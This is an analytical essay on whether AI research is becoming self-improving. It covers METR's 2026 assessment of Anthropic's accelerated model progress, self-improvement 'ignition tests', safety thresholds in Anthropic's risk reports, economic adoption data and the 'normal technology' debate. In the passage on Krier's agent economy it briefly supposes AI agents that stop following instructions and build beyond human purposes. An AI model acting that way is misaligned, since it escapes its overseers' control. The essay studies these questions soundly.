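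Even a feedback loop that weakens over time could matter a great deal. Ord describes a plausible path in which automation shortens each research cycle until it reaches a minimum length. Progress accelerates during that period, then continues at a much faster but constant exponential rate, and finally levels off. Even without compounding, a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. The sceptical position on *r* is therefore compatible with rapid progress over the coming decade, and Naam expects progress to be "incredibly rapid" by the standards of almost any other technology.

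### Testing an improved improver

The most direct test of compounding is whether an AI system that has improved itself is also better at making further improvements. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) calls this an "ignition test". The experimenters used AIDE, a research agent designed by people, to produce a better version of itself over 50 rounds of improvement. They then had both the original and the improved agent try to improve the new version further, giving each agent three runs of 50 rounds.

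The improved agent was not obviously worse at producing improvements, but three runs each were too few to show that it was better. The central claim therefore remains untested even in a small system, although the experiment would be easy to repeat with more runs.

A positive result over 50 rounds would not show that the gains would continue either. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns if the set of changes an agent can make is fixed and the quality of the result has a limit. The agent can avoid this only if that set keeps expanding, for example because it builds itself new tools. Freezing the model's weights does not necessarily fix the set, since the software around the model can still change.

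Frontier labs could run a much more informative version of the ignition test by giving successive models the same research programme and the same chips, then comparing how much each one improves the next model. They could also publish data that Cunningham and colleagues request, such as how they split research spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. An easier suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be rough but would help narrow down *q*, which outsiders now estimate largely from staff surveys.

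## Whether AI progress has already sped up

Estimates of the feedback loop depend on uncertain inputs, such as how much AI helps researchers and how quickly ideas run out. Checking whether models have started to improve faster is simpler. METR tried to do this for Anthropic, using internal data that outsiders rarely see, and published its assessment on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The summary line of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the important qualification "on well-specified tasks".

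### How METR investigated Anthropic

METR's investigators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

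The data included scores for models that Anthropic had not released. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR could date each model from the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. A public launch may come much later or not at all, so launch dates can hide recent progress. METR did not try out the unreleased models itself, and had not asked to.

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests and redact anything that was not public. It redacted most of the key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts for future models and details of possible bottlenecks. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other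 labs how to go faster.

Two other facts bear on METR's independence. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how labs allocate their computing power, but midway through the investigation the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its own computing power between capabilities and safety. One METR investigator had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the investigator's work.

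The redactions justify less confidence in METR's conclusion, but they are not evidence that the acceleration is smaller than METR thinks. METR saw the hidden evidence and still estimated the acceleration at about 2. It had also published the 2025 trial in which AI slowed developers down, so it has no record of flattering the labs. Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it in full might not have settled the question.

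### What METR measured

METR's main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Such an index has to put easy and hard tests on a single scale. For a related index of mathematics tests, Epoch AI used this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time, and one more point of ability raises its chance to 73%. A model that is already right 95% of the time gains only about 3 percentage points from the same improvement. So when models get nearly everything right, a small error in a score becomes a large error in estimated ability. METR noted that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated in this way.

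METR compared the rate at which scores rose after October 2025 with the earlier rate:

| METR's analysis | Rate relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

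A rate of 1.9 means that Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it previously made in nearly two. The confidence interval makes this look more certain than it is, because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Changing that assumption gives rates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well. So the public evidence alone is compatible with a barely noticeable acceleration.

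Lewis's objection that capability has no natural unit applies here. If points near the top of the scale are easier to gain than points lower down, progress will seem to speed up as models approach the top.

METR suggested two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. If the earlier scores are too low, 1.9 is probably an overestimate.

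How much METR's time horizon trend appears to have sped up depends heavily on the baseline. A doubling time of 3.6 months is nearly twice as fast as the original trend of seven months, but only about 1.2 times as fast as METR's estimate of 131 days for models since 2023.

### A single jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's scores rose sharply with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump might be temporary. Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new tier of larger models, so Anthropic may have trained it with more computing power than its usual trend would predict. If so, later models might return to a slower pace. The article also said that Anthropic may optimise more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its scores relative to Epoch AI's.

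Naam still saw no acceleration in September. Mowshowitz grants that anyone who looked only at public models could have seen a single jump at Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. The unreleased models make that reading much harder to defend. If progress had returned to its old pace after one jump, adding newer models should have lowered the estimated acceleration. Instead, the estimate rose from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to about 1.9.

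This counts against Naam's reading, but only for Anthropic's benchmark scores. Naam's later data show that models from OpenAI and Google progressed more slowly on employees' own tasks than METR's trend would predict. Those data cover different companies and less tidy work, so both findings could be correct.

In April 2026, Epoch AI had already found an acceleration, but an older one. It fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date, to each of four measures of AI capability. It compared the curves by fitting each one to earlier data and checking how well it predicted the next six months.

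For three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and the mathematics index), the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and one for other models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves fit the data nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

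The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and labs have not focused on these conditions in recent training. That fits the sceptics' view that progress has sped up mainly where labs have tried to speed it up. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

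The claim that AI progress has not accelerated at all is therefore hard to defend, at least for programming and mathematics. But the acceleration Epoch AI found began in 2024 with a new way of training and using models, when there was little sign that AI made researchers much faster. This suggests that a good idea from people can speed up progress considerably without much help from AI.

Epoch AI's result also makes METR's comparison harder to interpret, because METR's baseline period includes the arrival of reasoning models. The slower progress before those models lowers the baseline, while the one-off jump when they arrived raises it. METR warned that an unusually slow stretch before late 2025 could exaggerate the later increase.

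### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called this guess substantially uncertain. METR could estimate the acceleration from test scores, but to identify the cause it had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI, and no lab has a comparable research team that works without AI.

Anthropic's employees disagreed about the main cause of the faster pace. One told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. That is plausible, because the models improved a lot over that period. But it means AI took over as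 the main cause while the pace stayed high. Cotra also notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for this view.

METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation, that training compute had started growing faster. Epoch AI's Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Growth at a steady rate does not explain why progress sped up, but it would help explain the change if a rising share of the computing power went to experiments.

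This is the basis of Tadepalli's objection that AI deserves less than half of the credit. Suppose AI doubles the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers and the company doubles their chips in response. Progress then becomes twice as fast, but with Greenblatt's weights, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If the same split applies to everything METR attributes to AI, AI labour's share is about 44% (55% of 80%).

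AI arguably also caused the purchase of the chips, since Anthropic would have had less use for them without more productive researchers. Both ways of counting are reasonable. The larger share, which credits AI with the chips, is more relevant to forecasting a company that can keep buying them, while the smaller share is more relevant to an explosion driven by software alone, because the supply of chips would not grow with each improvement.

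Revenue is another possible cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Revenue growth has therefore accelerated, while spending growth has been steady, and the extra revenue can pay for more chips and staff.

METR's account is mainly about AI that helps people do research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

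### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic publicly concluded in its August 2026 risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI (Benzinga, 2026). It had lowered its confidence in this conclusion because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, called the document a "moderately positive update overall", assuming the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

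The private version, which METR read, was less definite. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. It then added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate its own value for one of the company's main indicators, which was 1.97 times the earlier pace.

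The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was consistent with that number. METR fairly objected that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Most people would take the public wording to mean that the company was some way below 2, and few would guess that the company thought it might already be above 2.

The two numbers also measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it would be without AI, while METR's 1.9 compares one period with an earlier one and includes every cause of the change. If AI supplied 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9, it raised the pace to only about 1.7 times the earlier rate. That is less than a factor of 2, although a comparison with no AI would give a higher figure, because AI was already giving some help in the earlier period. METR's November estimate therefore does not prove that Anthropic's August statement was false.

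The exact number matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold. In May, METR (2026) complained that the company's February risk report overlooked the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the November assessment, agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

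Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, went further and concluded that Anthropic had already met its threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic had said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. By Cotra's account, the threshold requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase must be plausibly attributable to AI.

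The second condition seems to be met, since "plausibly" is a low standard. It is less clear that the first is met, because METR's baseline is the rate over about a year and a half, and Anthropic's fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much may have been higher. METR's more cautious wording, that a threshold had plausibly been crossed, fits the evidence better.

### Why a doubled pace is not yet a self-sustaining loop

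A doubled pace could come from a one-off boost, a weak feedback loop or the beginning of an explosion. In the standard model, a one-off boost fades. Suppose software was improving threefold a year, β is 1, and AI suddenly doubles the pace but its contribution then stops growing. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after a year the pace is only about 1.2 times the old one. Cotra uses the same reasoning to argue that if AI sustained the faster pace, its contribution must have kept growing.

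A feedback loop can keep progress at a faster pace without being self-sustaining. If each gain in software leads to another gain half as large, the total is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which adds up to 2. In general, if growth in staff and chips stays constant, the long-run result is

pace with the loop = pace without the loop / (1 − r)

An *r* of 0.5 doubles the pace, and an *r* of 0.9 makes it ten times as fast. In both cases, progress still depends on people adding staff and chips, and the pace levels off. The sum has no limit only when *r* reaches 1. A loop about halfway to that threshold would therefore produce a lasting doubling. If software supplied only half of all progress before, its pace would have to triple to double the overall pace, and *r* would be about two-thirds.

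One year of data cannot show whether the acceleration compounds. A pace that rose steadily from 1 to 2.8 during the year would have the same average as a constant pace of 1.9, but the two would lead to very different results in 2027. Cotra's argument that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year assumes that the acceleration does compound. METR's measurement is consistent with that assumption but does not establish it.

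METR's finding is nevertheless uncomfortable for sceptics who think the loop is very weak. An uplift between 1.5 and 2.5, the range that seemed reasonable for Anthropic in mid-2026, implies an *r* of only about 0.1 to 0.2. The acceleration METR measured seems to require considerably more uplift. Using Greenblatt's weights, METR's 80% and the assumption that software supplied half of earlier progress gives these results:

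| Acceleration | Part due to AI | Required speed of software progress | Required uplift in labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 1.72 times | 2.4 times | about 5 |
| 1.4 times | 1.32 times | 1.6 times | about 2.5 |

Only the lower estimate fits the evidence from surveys and code counts. Uplift may have grown quickly between mid-2026 and October, or it may have been higher all along. Anthropic may also have accelerated less than its main index suggests, or more of its gain may have come from additional chips. Outsiders cannot choose between these explanations, though the redacted evidence presumably helped METR do so.

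Cotra's higher estimate, an uplift of about 10, also allows for ideas becoming harder to find. It is close to the result of informal polls on Slack, Anthropic's internal messaging system, in which staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work in October. Staff voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Developers have judged their own speed badly in the past, so the polls add little support for the estimate.

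Mowshowitz thought METR's result should not have surprised people. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, but Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. Mowshowitz is right that the public evidence was moving in this direction. But the system cards and METR's assessment use much of the same company data, so they are not independent evidence.

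### Whether discoveries have accelerated too

These measurements come mostly from tasks with clear answers, and METR is uncertain how far they reflect broader real-world ability. The rejected papers in the shadow evaluations suggest that researchers who can solve well-specified problems twice as fast do not necessarily find useful things to work on twice as fast.

An alternative is to count discoveries. In August 2026, according to METR's *Notes*, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such records improve on AECI because they measure results that people wanted for their own sake, and because anyone can check them without a lab's permission.

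A count of discovered software flaws gives minor and major ones equal weight unless someone adjusts for importance. The count can also rise because more people are searching or reporting what they find, even if each researcher achieves no more than before. And success in mathematics or in finding software flaws is unusually easy to verify, so an acceleration there would not show that messier research had sped up as well.

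In April, METR examined the question of cause more directly by classifying contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, as human or agent work. Anthropic's published index lacks this kind of information. However, improvements to a small model may not carry over to a frontier one.

Cunningham and Rush's study came too early to include OpenAI's October release of results on 372 mathematical problems. That release greatly increased the number of discoveries, but part of the increase may reflect a backlog of problems that a new model could solve and few people had tried. The numbers for 2027 will be more informative, because models will have had time to work through the easier problems.

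## How fast better models change the economy

Models change the economy only when people use them, so a lab can double the pace at which its models improve without noticeably changing wages, prices or output. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest changes to take decades. They accept much stronger claims about what models can do than LeCun or Marcus does, so results that count against other sceptics' arguments do little to weaken theirs.

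### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan and Kapoor set out their framework in April 2025, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They mean that AI will reach the economy by the same slow route as those did. Narayanan's most recent version of that route, in the AI as Normal Technology keynote of July 2026, has four stages:

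1. **Methods.** Researchers improve what models can do, which currently happens very fast.
2. **Products.** Companies turn those abilities into something useful. Programmers, for example, work with coding agents and not with bare language models.
3. **Early adoption.** People try the products and learn how to use them well. Many programmers began with "vibe coding", in which they accepted whatever the model wrote, and later learned to supervise it.
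4. **Adaptation.** Organisations, training and laws change to make full use of the technology. Narayanan speculates that companies may one day build software for each team instead of buying the same program as everyone else. He expects this stage to take decades and thinks that it has not really begun, even in software.

The slowest stage largely determines the total time. Suppose, as an invented example, that the four stages take one, one, three and 20 years. If AI makes the one-year research stage ten times as fast, the total falls from 25 years to 24.1. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to an economy instead of a lab. The result assumes that better models do not also shorten the later stages, which critics of the argument dispute.

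Electricity shows why adaptation can take so long. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove all the machines through gears and belts. Owners first replaced the engine with electric power and left everything else as it was, with disappointing results. The large gains came when they realised they could send power wherever they needed it, and rearranged the factory around the assembly line. They also had to train and hire workers differently. Narayanan expects companies to be similarly disappointed if they treat AI agents as "drop-in replacements" for employees.

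Some limits lie outside any company's control. A new medicine may need trials with thousands of people over 10 to 15 years, however quickly AI designs it.

Narayanan also thinks the models' unreliability slows their effect on the economy. His team tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A reliable agent gives consistent results, handles small changes in its environment, detects its own failures, and does no lasting damage when it fails. A lab could remove much of this barrier with a better model, unlike the barrier of slow institutions.

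*Lab vs. Life* contrasts the framework with AI 2027, a scenario in which a lab develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that research and real-world use depend on each other, so a lab cannot finish the research alone and then release the result. Their claim is about how AI progresses as well as how it spreads, and the evidence for it is weaker.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have revised

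Their view of recursive self-improvement (RSI) has changed a good deal. In September 2025, they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that the AI community was "nowhere close to RSI". Ten months later, Narayanan asked the ICML audience to suppose that a company achieved it within a year, and described it as achievable in the lab. He still held that no lab milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

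The guide says the argument applies even if AI begins to improve itself, because better technical design cannot remove limits outside the system. In a footnote, however, Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if RSI is achieved. In the keynote, Narayanan calls the framework correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, and gives RSI as a possible cause. These statements are compatible, but they make the framework a poor argument against RSI, because it describes what normally happens between an invention and its economic effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that self-improvement could be an exception.

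They have also changed their minds about why AI adoption feels so fast. At first they blamed a cognitive bias that makes people see the change they are living through as larger than earlier ones. They now think the feeling has a real cause. In the 1990s, most people took years to buy a computer and get online, which gave them time to learn. A new AI feature reaches hundreds of millions of people at once, and they must decide immediately whether to use it.

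They insist that this is deployment, not diffusion. Almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. When OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, use rose sharply. The example supports their distinction, but it also shows that a product change can quickly remove a barrier. The barriers they consider most stubborn are of a different kind, such as institutions that need reform.

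### A self-improving model is not a self-improving economy

Krier makes the related argument in Technologik that people who expect RSI to transform society within a few years are describing a self-improving economy with no human or physical constraints. Better training code does not produce such an economy, because companies still have to connect models to old systems, comply with regulations, deal with lawsuits and persuade people to change how they work.

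A sufficiently capable AI might find ways around these obstacles, but that would take time too. Krier agrees that such workarounds are possible, and compares them with India's pharmaceutical industry in the 1990s, which avoided the costs of Western research by inventing much cheaper ways to manufacture drugs. The Indian companies still needed years of trials and negotiations with regulators before they changed the industry.

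He also considers an economy in which AI agents trade mostly with one another. Someone asks an AI system to invent and mass-produce a cure for Alzheimer's disease. The system pays a second agent for a data centre, that agent pays a third for copper and steel, and the third pays a fourth for a power station. Such an economy can grow without anyone buying a finished product.

This is a large concession, because it removes consumer demand as a firm limit on growth. Krier replies that the agents would still work towards a human purpose, and would have to deal with biology, property, law and people's judgements about acceptable risk. He assumes the agents follow instructions. If they did not, human purposes would no longer limit what they built, though physical constraints would remain.

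Krier's view is closer to the labs' than the word "sceptic" suggests. He thinks a period of very high economic growth may be coming and doubts only that the wider economy will grow at an ever-increasing rate this decade.

### Adoption and profits in 2026

Three surveys published in the second half of 2026 allow a rough test of how fast AI is changing the economy. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 16% of US employees use AI at work every day and 53% at least a few times a year. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 37% of surveyed companies saw any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

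| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 25% (Census Bureau) | US businesses that use AI | The size of the business and how much it uses AI |
| 16% (Gallup) | US employees who say they use AI daily | What they use it for and whether it helps |
| 37% (McKinsey) | Surveyed companies that report any effect on operating profit | The size of the effect and any gains that went to customers |

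Counting users makes AI's role in the economy look larger than it is. If the 16% who use AI daily used it for one hour of an eight-hour day, they would be using it for 2% of all working hours. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan cited an older estimate that 40% of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

The profit figure is harder to interpret. A company can report "any effect" whether AI raises its profit by 0.1% or 20%, so gains among the 37% could grow considerably without changing the share. Competition can also hide gains, because if every law firm drafts contracts in half the time and cuts its prices, clients benefit but the firms' profits may not rise. Still, if AI had been spreading quickly from trials into core business, more companies would probably have noticed some effect, so the flat share is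 good evidence for the sceptics.

Narayanan and Kapoor's framework predicts broad but shallow use, with few visible profits, at an early stage. Lee Vinsel, who writes the newsletter How to Think About Technology, went further in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (November 2026), saying that people are taking up generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable".

But these figures are weak evidence for a slow transformation over a fast one that has yet to begin. Someone who expects AI to replace whole jobs in 2028 would also expect modest profits in 2026. And adoption by a quarter of businesses within about four years of ChatGPT's release is not obviously slow. The framework's main prediction is that reorganisation takes decades, which four years of data can hardly test.

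### What happened to software engineers

Software engineering is a better test because the models are unusually good at it, adoption has been quick and few regulations limit their use. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering something the team can take responsibility for. AI has mainly shortened the writing.

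They cite a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in which AI agents raised the number of lines written eightfold but the number of software releases by only 30%. Amdahl's law gives a similar result. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was originally about a third of the work. Making that third eight times as fast would make the whole job 1.4 times as fast, and making it instant would make the job only 1.5 times as fast. The comparison is rough, because lines of code don't measure speed and releases vary in size, but it supports the view that writing code was not the main constraint.

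The other two parts are less certain to keep resisting automation. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once AI can make a certain kind of decision, that kind of decision no longer gives a company an advantage over its rivals, and people move on to harder ones. This has been true of programming so far, but it won't be if AI gets better at the harder decisions faster than people can move on to them.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite economists at the Federal Reserve who found that the number of software engineers was still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. Over three years, that gap would leave roughly 9% fewer engineers than otherwise. The economists could not count the self-employed, so some of the missing engineers may have started businesses. Even so, the effect is substantial, and it weakens the claim that AI has not replaced anyone.

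Layoffs are weaker evidence of AI's effect on jobs. Since March 2025, New York State has asked companies that file notices of mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. By late May 2026, only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of about 25,000 affected workers. Companies may not want to admit this to a regulator, although some have told investors that AI explains their cuts. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider layoffs the wrong place to look. Laying people off is expensive and loses knowledge that agents lack, so an employer that needs fewer workers usually hires more slowly instead.

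### Young workers and missing white-collar jobs

If companies respond to AI by hiring less, people starting their careers should be affected first. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This is a gap between groups, so it does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs.

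The Banque de France reported in *Generative AI* (October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but the total number of people employed has not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring there also fell in jobs that have little to do with AI.

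The American and French results are reasonably consistent. Employers could be hiring fewer beginners in exposed jobs while keeping their existing staff, which would create a gap in employment among the young but hardly change total employment. The Canadian result is a reason for caution about the cause. Hiring can weaken for many reasons, such as higher interest rates or the end of the pandemic boom in technology jobs, and most of them affect young workers first. Comparing exposed and unexposed jobs controls for causes that affect both equally, but not for a slump that happens to hit software companies hardest.

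The largest estimate, from the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, is that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict (Axios, *1m+ missing jobs*, November 2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

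The 1.5 million figure depends on how well the old trend describes what would have happened without AI. Something other than AI probably started the decline, because it began in 2023, when models could do very little work by themselves. In early 2025, AI was still slowing down the experienced programmers in METR's trial, but it may well explain part of the more recent gap.

Employers' expectations of AI could also lead to job cuts. In a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, which Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI already in use. Jobs can therefore disappear before AI can do them, so employment figures can overstate what AI does as well as understate it.

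### Replies to the argument from slow adoption

Adoption figures reflect the effects of older models. McKinsey published its survey in August, before OpenAI and Anthropic released the models that can finish a week's work, and a company that buys a new tool may need a year to see the effect in its accounts. This is a fair objection to using the 2026 figures as a forecast. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan, who thinks that much of AI's economic potential already exists and that companies could spend decades realising it even if models stopped improving. If adoption sped up sharply within months of each new model, that would be evidence against his view.

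A more serious reply concerns AI that can replace a whole worker. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, argues that the dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything a person can, including manage other AIs, and that if it can, it is "almost tautological" that no jobs will remain. This doesn't follow, because law or customers' preferences can reserve work for people. The dispute is also largely about when AI will reach that point, which theahura's argument doesn't address. But Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027.

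The comparison with electricity would then fail in an important way. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around itself, but AI of the kind Patel describes could plan a company's reorganisation, write software to connect its old systems and do the work of staff who had not yet been retrained. New companies could use agents from the start and have nothing to reorganise. This could make the adaptation stage much shorter, but it would not remove the need for clinical trials, construction or planning permission, and new companies usually take years to win customers from old ones.

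It also requires AI that is good at almost everything. Cunningham and colleagues consider it possible that the gains will be confined to AI research. In that case, a lab could automate its own work without having AI that can do an accountant's job.

Narayanan's answer is partly political. He argues that societies can use law and professional norms to keep people accountable for important work, and that AI systems which own companies and fire staff would be "already dystopian" even if they did what people wanted. This argument gives people a reason to want slow change, but it doesn't show that change will be slow, and a company or country that chose differently might gain an advantage. The original essay described "AI is normal technology" as both a prediction and a prescription, and here the prediction depends on people following the prescription.

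Better models have already had effects within months in some fields. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, points to the thousands of previously unknown flaws that AI found in widely used software in one year, and to the famous mathematical problems it has solved. Both kinds of result are easy to check, and a small team can produce them without rearranging a factory.

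Security is the more troubling case for Narayanan and Kapoor, because an attacker doesn't need the victim to adopt anything. A hospital that has never used AI still has to repair its systems if someone else's model finds a flaw in them. Slow diffusion gives an organisation time to adapt only when it can decide whether to use the technology. The later steps still take time, since someone has to install each repair. Nobody has shown that the mathematical results have affected the wider economy.

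The LessWrong post *ai is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies. The logic is sound, since a slow start is compatible with both a slow and a fast finish. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, thinks their strongest arguments dispute the speed and scale of change but not its direction. That describes Narayanan and Kapoor well, since they expect a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

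### Slow adoption and fast laboratories

Low adoption elsewhere is almost no guide to the pace of progress inside the labs. While McKinsey's profit figure stayed at 37%, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. A lab can skip much of the process that other companies must go through to adopt a new model. Its researchers are the first to use each model, they understand it unusually well, and they can change their own procedures in an afternoon. Labs have their own bottlenecks, but they avoid external obstacles such as a hospital's purchasing rules.

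Narayanan and Kapoor have made much the same point against some of their supporters. Interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed many people in 2025. They called this strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, because they had predicted slow effects even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly.

Adoption affects the labs because sales eventually have to pay for training and, as Krier adds in Technologik, customers' use shows developers what to improve. If customers lost interest, labs would eventually have to buy fewer chips. But a minority of heavy users can pay for a great deal, and Todd calculates that frontier companies' revenue was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026, which gives no sign that money is short. A sharp fall in that growth would be much better evidence of a coming slowdown in the labs than the share of businesses that haven't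 yet tried AI.

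## Commercial motives and the record of past forecasts

Much of the evidence about self-improving AI comes from companies that profit if people believe in it. A frontier lab that seems close to building self-improving machines will find it easier to raise the billions of dollars it needs for chips, compete for a small number of researchers and get a hearing from politicians on how to regulate AI. Critics charge that the labs therefore exaggerate how close they are.

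Some critics claim that executives don't believe their own forecasts. Others claim only that people who do believe them have reasons to publish their most striking figures and say less about the rest. This milder charge is much easier to defend because it doesn't assume dishonesty, and it is still a good reason to treat the labs' claims with caution.

### The slowdown proposal

Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public on 1 June 2026. The week before, it had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, which put it above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Three days after the filing, it published *When AI builds itself*, in which it asked for an option to slow or pause frontier AI development.

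The proposal was conditional and short on detail. Anthropic wanted "a global coordination mechanism", loosely modelled on the agreements that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. All the leading labs would have to take part, and each would have to show credibly that it had slowed down. Anthropic said it would spend the following months discussing the idea with governments, researchers and rival companies. It did not answer Scientific American's questions about how the mechanism would work, or about the criticism that it overstates what its systems can do.

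Giansiracusa told the magazine, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down." He thought Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wanted to keep going at full speed, and he saw "zero chance" of a slowdown because Elon Musk, for one, would never agree to it. Riedl aimed his remark about a "hype train" at all the big AI companies.

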